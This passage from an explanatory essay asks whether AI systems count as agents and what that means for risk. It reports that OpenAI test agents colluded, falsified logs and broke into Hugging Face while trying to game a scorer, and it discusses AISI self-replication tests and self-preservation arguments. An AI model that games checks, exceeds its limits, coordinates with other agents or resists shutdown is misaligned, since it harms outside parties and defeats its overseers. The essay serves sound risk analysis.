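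The researchers measured people's feeling of control indirectly. When people do something on purpose, the time between the action and its effect tends to seem shorter than it is. Psychologists call this intentional binding and use it as a sign that someone feels in control, because it doesn't occur when people's movements are involuntary.

The researchers ran the first experiment online during the pandemic with 36 participants, and excluded one. In each round, the participant pressed a key, a beep followed, a synthetic voice said a direction such as "left", and a square on the screen moved that way. The gap between each event and the next lasted a fraction of a second. In half of the 120 rounds the participant chose the direction with an arrow key, and in the other half they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. After each round they estimated the length of one gap. On average,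 they underestimated the gap between the key and the beep, estimated the gap before the voice about correctly, and overestimated the gap before the square moved. Choosing the direction made no significant difference to their estimates.

Moving a square had little purpose, so the second experiment used a game. Participants moved a ghost left or right to win or lose 10 points, and the voice responded directly to the key press, without a beep. This time the researchers also asked participants to rate how far they had caused the movement, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"). They analysed results from 47 of the 50 participants.

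| | Participant chose the direction | Computer chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feeling of control over the voice | Yes | Yes |
| Immediate feeling of control over the ghost's movement | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Later judgement of having caused the movement | Mostly yes | Mostly no |

After an adjustment for the length of each gap, the estimates were on average 42 milliseconds too short for the gap before the voice and 31 milliseconds too long for the gap before the movement, though the second figure could be due to chance. The adjustment also means that zero is a typical estimate in the experiment, not a correct one. The results therefore suggest that people felt more control over the voice than over the movement, but they are weaker evidence that people felt no control over the movement. Didion and colleagues didn't include a version in which the participant moved the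 ghost without the voice, so the experiment can't show how much giving an instruction reduced the feeling of control.

The difference in the later judgements is easier to apply to Ana. If she tells her assistant to send Maria a particular message, she will probably think she caused it to be sent, even if sending it doesn't feel like her own movement. If she tells the assistant to sort out her week, she is closer to the person pressing the space bar. She may sincerely feel the resulting emails have little to do with her, although she gave the assistant access to her inbox and told it to go ahead.

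Didion and colleagues conclude that designers can't rely on an instinctive feeling of responsibility. They suggest adding "friction", so that people stop and think about what they are asking for. The assistant could show Ana the recipients and the attachment before sending anything. Desai and Riedl likewise want AI agents to explain themselves in time for users to prevent a mistake. But if Ana has to approve forty emails a day, she may soon approve them without looking, and the company shouldn't be able to pass all the responsibility to her by asking for her approval.

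The experiment also can't show whether people accept responsibility when their instructions turn out badly, because the people who said "It was me" had nearly always just won 10 points. Players who chose the direction picked the winning one in 99.23 per cent of rounds, and the researchers removed the few losing choices from the analysis.

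## What the classification changes in assessing risk

People who decide that computers aren't agents sometimes conclude that computers can't be very dangerous either. One version of the argument goes like this:

- Only an agent can pursue harmful ends.
- Computers are not agents.
- So computers cannot pursue harmful ends.

If agency requires everything Margaryan says it does, the conclusion may well be true of present computers. But it only rules out machines that intend harm, and machines can also do a lot of harm unintentionally.

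### An attack nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR calls each separate run of a model with its tools an agent, using the word in the broad sense common in computer science.

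OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of these agents to measure how well they could find and exploit security flaws. Each was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents assigned to them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others.

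About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could pass. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, and they were trying to get round that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built it.

The numbers are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They had no record of some of the agents' messages, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. But OpenAI accepts that its models carried out the attack.

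Barandiaran and Almendros could say that these were automata with no purposes of their own, while Dennett could say that they wanted a passing score, since that explains most of what they did. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents wished Hugging Face any harm, so someone who denies that computers have harmful ends may be right about this case. But the company had intruders in its systems whichever description is correct.

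The agents changed their approach when one failed, so guarding against them requires predicting what they will try next. A defender of the argument could reply that hurricanes do harm too, and that we should prepare for dangerous software as we prepare for storms. But a storm doesn't look for the weakest part of a sea wall, so the builder can plan around how high the water will rise. The agents are more like burglars, who will try another way in if they find the front door locked. We can predict their behaviour from goals, as we do with a chess program, without taking a view on whether the software has purposes of its own.

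Barandiaran and Almendros warn against taking comfort from their conclusion. They think it ignores what language models can really do to treat them as simple statistical machines and attribute most of the danger to people who believe the hype. If that view were right, correcting the belief would remove most of the danger.

Barandiaran and Almendros also point to a danger that comes from machines having no purposes of their own. A ruler who wants to evict thousands of families needs clerks and police officers, and some of them may refuse. If automata handle the paperwork and give the orders, fewer people are in a position to disobey. A system that made its own norms might refuse too, though, as they point out, it might also revolt against people who meant well. Whether a machine has purposes of its own therefore affects which dangers to expect, but a machine without them can still be dangerous.

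### Switching it off in time

Another reassuring argument starts from the fact that people keep computers running:

- Computers depend on people for power, repairs and new chips.
- People can always stop whatever depends on them.
- So people can always stop computers.

The premise about computers is mostly true of large models in service, but the premise about stopping things is false. A dictator depends on farmers for food and on engineers for electricity, and he would lose power if they all stopped work. But each of them is afraid to stop alone, many don't know what the others think, and some are doing well under his rule. To stop something, people need the means, but they must also know that they should, want to, and act before the damage is done.

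OpenAI had the means to stop the agents throughout the Hugging Face incident, because they were running on its systems. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents carried out much of the breach within 13 hours. An attack that short doesn't need new chips or a technician, so it made no difference whether the machines could have run for ten years without people.

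There were signs of trouble before the July attack. By 26 May, models in testing had reached the open internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed. OpenAI later wrote that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs of agents probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May. He and others who examined the evidence saw no sign that this earlier activity led to a breach. On 21 July, more than a week after the July attack began, OpenAI told the public about it.

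Most of the agents had stopped by then. Many stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. It found no record of anyone switching them off because of the attack.

A system can also be hard to assess because it can alter the evidence of what it does. METR found that some agents had tried to falsify records of their actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked contained some false entries, all on a small scale. If a system can write in the log, a person who relies on that log to decide when to switch the system off may be misled.

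A system that depends on people may have a reason to resist them, because they can turn it off. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that self-preservation is likely to emerge as a means to almost any goal. Ana's assistant, for example, can't reschedule a meeting if somebody turns it off first. A system that was good enough at planning, and whose only goal was to reschedule the meeting, could work out that it should avoid being turned off. It wouldn't need a metabolism, a fear of death or any interest in survival for its own sake. Whether a real system reasons this way depends on its training, and Ana's assistant would more likely leave the job unfinished.

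### Copies on other people's computers

Switching off one computer doesn't stop a copy of the model that is running somewhere else. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore tests whether models have the abilities needed to copy themselves across the internet. These include getting money and computing power, moving a copy onto a new computer, and keeping it running there.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on a set of 11 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and had more trouble with the later stages. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. The tests are simplified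 and, where possible, use simulated versions of services such as payment processors.

To see why the order matters, suppose a system has a 60 per cent chance of getting through each of four stages. Its chance of getting through all four is

0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13.

That is much less alarming than 60 per cent. But many copies of a model can run at once. If 20 of them tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is

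1 − 0.87²⁰ ≈ 0.94.

The real success rate isn't known. The attempts also wouldn't be independent, because copies of one model share its weaknesses and the first failure might alert people to the other attempts. The example shows only that a low success rate per attempt gives little protection if a system can try often and nobody notices the failures.

The tests are better at showing what a model can't do than what it can. AISI reasons that a model that fails some of the necessary steps probably can't replicate by itself, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't mean a model would spontaneously try to copy itself. In December 2025, AISI described the evidence of models copying themselves outside controlled environments as limited. Developers have released much more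 capable models since these 2025 results, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can't do.

A copy that escaped would still depend on people. It would run on a company's computers and a city's electricity, and somebody would replace the broken parts, but those people might not know it was there. Its position would be similar to that of a head louse, which needs a human host to stay alive and does best if the host doesn't notice it.

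### Running without anyone

Surviving for years with no people at all is far harder. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later took part in METR's investigation, proposed calling a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Such a population would need robots to maintain power stations and buildings. To grow, it would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build somewhere to put them.

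AI Impacts, a research group, puts the lifetime of the chips at about five to seven years. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and each lasts six years, it needs about

100,000 ÷ (6 × 365) ≈ 46

new chips a day. Making them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Only a few companies can do each step, they are in different countries, and much of what their employees know isn't written down anywhere.

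The OpenLife agents couldn't even earn 15 dollars a day, so nobody claims that present systems are close to not needing humans, but informed people disagree widely about how long that will take. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates the question with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
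| When AI could run without people | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, with 50 years as his middle estimate |
| Chance that it never happens | No figure given | 10 to 20 per cent |
| What holds robots back | Mostly their ability to think | Hands, balance, battery life and the cost of repairs |
| Unwritten knowledge in chip factories | AI could learn it through training, or by trial and error | Recovering it without the experts might take decades |

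Lee's main evidence is how slowly machines have spread even after they worked. Six years before the debate, he watched small robots deliver lunches around a university campus and wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Cotra expects AI companies to push automation much harder, because demand for chips is growing faster than factories can meet it and automating those factories would be very profitable.

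Some arithmetic helps to show what they disagree about. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. After ten years they will have made

10,000 × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 10.2 million.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need the work of tens of millions of people, so ten years of doubling could produce roughly enough robots, particularly if they work day and night. But if robots wear out in a year, only the 5.1 million made in the last year will still be working, and many of those will be busy repairing the others. Lee's doubts about repair therefore matter as much as the rate of production. Both would change their minds in response to trends anyone can follow, such as how many humanoid robots companies make, what they cost and how often they break. Cotra also says robots may not be the only route, since very advanced AI might invent tiny machines that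 reproduce as bacteria do. There is even less evidence about how long that would take.

The number of people an AI system needs may matter long before it reaches zero. A system that needs tens of millions of people needs something like a functioning economy, but it might be able to bribe or threaten them if it needs only a few thousand. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes the decisions and directs people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra also thinks AI systems might be able to take control of the world while still relying on people for essential physical work.

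AI Impacts draws a more comforting conclusion from AI's dependence on people: an AI that killed everyone would be committing suicide. That would give the AI a good reason not to do it, if it understood its situation and wanted to go on existing. But many critics of machine agency say that computers have no stake in their own survival. If they are right, the threat of its own destruction wouldn't deter a machine. It is therefore inconsistent to argue both that AI is harmless because it cares about nothing and that it will spare us because it needs us.

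### Limiting agency

So far the word "agent" has made little difference to the assessment of risk. Some researchers think it should matter a great deal, because they see agency as what makes advanced AI dangerous. Bengio and colleagues define agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. They worry most about systems that combine agency with superhuman intelligence, and they propose building systems that have such intelligence without agency.

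Scientist AI is a proposed system with two parts. One would produce theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. If asked how likely an email was to expose private information, for example, the system might answer 30 per cent, but it would have no goal of getting the email sent or stopped.

But a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a widely trusted system predicts that a candidate will lose, her supporters may stay at home. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions, and would then be steering events. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. They also want to train the system toward an objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the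 real world.

People can easily turn a good predictor into an agent. A short program could use it to predict which of a hundred possible emails would be most likely to make Maria agree, send that email, and repeat the process with her reply. The assembled system would then be pursuing a goal, even though the predictor hadn't changed. Bengio and colleagues expect that companies may build agents anyway, and one of the main uses they propose for Scientist AI is as a guard. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and block the action if that chance exceeded a threshold, which people would still have to set.

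Other researchers would rather measure agency and limit it. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, measure agency along three dimensions and want regulators to limit them.

| | What they would watch or limit | What less of it could mean for Ana's assistant |
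|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Reaching goals without instructions on how, affecting the world without a person in between, acting as if toward a measurable objective, long-term planning | Ana approves each email before it goes out |
| Bengio and colleagues | Breadth of knowledge, scope of action, how far ahead it plans | It knows only about calendars, writes drafts and plans one day ahead |
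| Boddy and Joseph | Rigid preferences, operating independently, persisting with goals | It asks when it is unsure and gives up after a few failures |

None of these proposals requires deciding whether the assistant is really an agent. Chan and colleagues say only that a system acts "as if" it had an objective, and they set aside questions of consciousness and moral agency. They also distinguish agency from running without supervision. They don't count a factory robot that welds cars unsupervised as an agent, because it follows fixed steps and affects only the cars.

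Boddy and Joseph hope to measure their dimensions inside the model. Researchers have already trained simple detectors, called probes, to find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to its guesses about a user's age or education, and then changed those guesses by strengthening or weakening the patterns. Boddy and Joseph would do the same for persistence and the other dimensions:

new activity = old activity + α × v.

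Here v is the pattern associated with a trait such as persistence, and α is how much to strengthen or weaken it. Regulators could then require tests before release, allow less agency in sensitive industries, and ban systems above a certain level of agency. Insurers could charge more for systems that score high on agency.

The proposal is attractive because an inspector could in principle check a dial's reading, whereas nobody can inspect a system for "being an agent". But Boddy and Joseph haven't yet shown that the dials work, and they say the approach needs testing. They also suggest giving systems in critical infrastructure high persistence to make them reliable. The Hugging Face incident raises a problem for this suggestion, because persistence also helps a system carry on with the wrong task. According to Metz and Stone, an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent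 did most of the work in the attack.

The other problem is that they would measure only a single system. METR found that the agents, working together, reached some milestones that none could have reached alone. A thousand assistants could each be within the legal limit and still do something as a group that the limit was meant to prevent. A regulator would have to measure what the assistants could do together, which depends on whether they can communicate.

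### The company in the sentence

Critics worry that calling AI systems agents hides the people behind them. Chan and colleagues describe the view of Leufer and others that AI agency is a myth that makes the systems seem mysterious and conceals the decisions and badly paid work that go into them. Barandiaran and Almendros add that calling language models agents without intelligence helps companies market them and misplaces human responsibility.

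The "rogue" agents in the reporting on Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI chose to launch tens of thousands of them, set them hacking tasks, and turned off safeguards that it normally uses. The word "rogue" suggests instead that the agents had left their owner and were acting by themselves. A reader who learns only that 700 agents attacked a company might never ask about OpenAI's choices.

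Chan and colleagues agree with most of this criticism but come to the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who rule out agency in AI systems won't notice when they are handing control to those systems. In their view, talking about a system's agency doesn't excuse its makers, any more than calling someone an employee excuses an employer who hired him carelessly. Thinking about the people behind a machine can also make someone trust it too much. In a study of emergencies that they mention, people followed a robot into further danger, apparently because they trusted its designers to know what they were doing.

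Leaving out the agents would also hide part of what happened. "OpenAI attacked Hugging Face" suggests that somebody at OpenAI planned the attack, and an investigator who believed that would look for the person who ordered it. As far as anyone has reported, nobody did. To prevent another attack, investigators need to know why OpenAI ran the test as it did and missed the warnings in May, and why 700 agents joined in when many had recognised that the attack was outside their task.
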